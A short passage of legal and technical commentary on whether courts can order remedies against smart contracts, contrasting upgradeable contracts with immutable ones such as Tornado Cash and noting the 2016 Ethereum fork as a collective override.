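If a contract wrongly takes an honest agent's deposit, a court can order whoever holds its upgrade key to return the money, but if the contract is unchangeable, the court may find nobody to order. The appeals court described the Tornado Cash contracts as beyond anyone's control, which is true of any single person. But if enough of Ethereum's users agreed, they could move the ether held in an unchangeable contract, just as the 2016 fork moved ether without the consent of whoever controlled it. A judge would have trouble ordering them to do so, because they are thousands of people in many countries.
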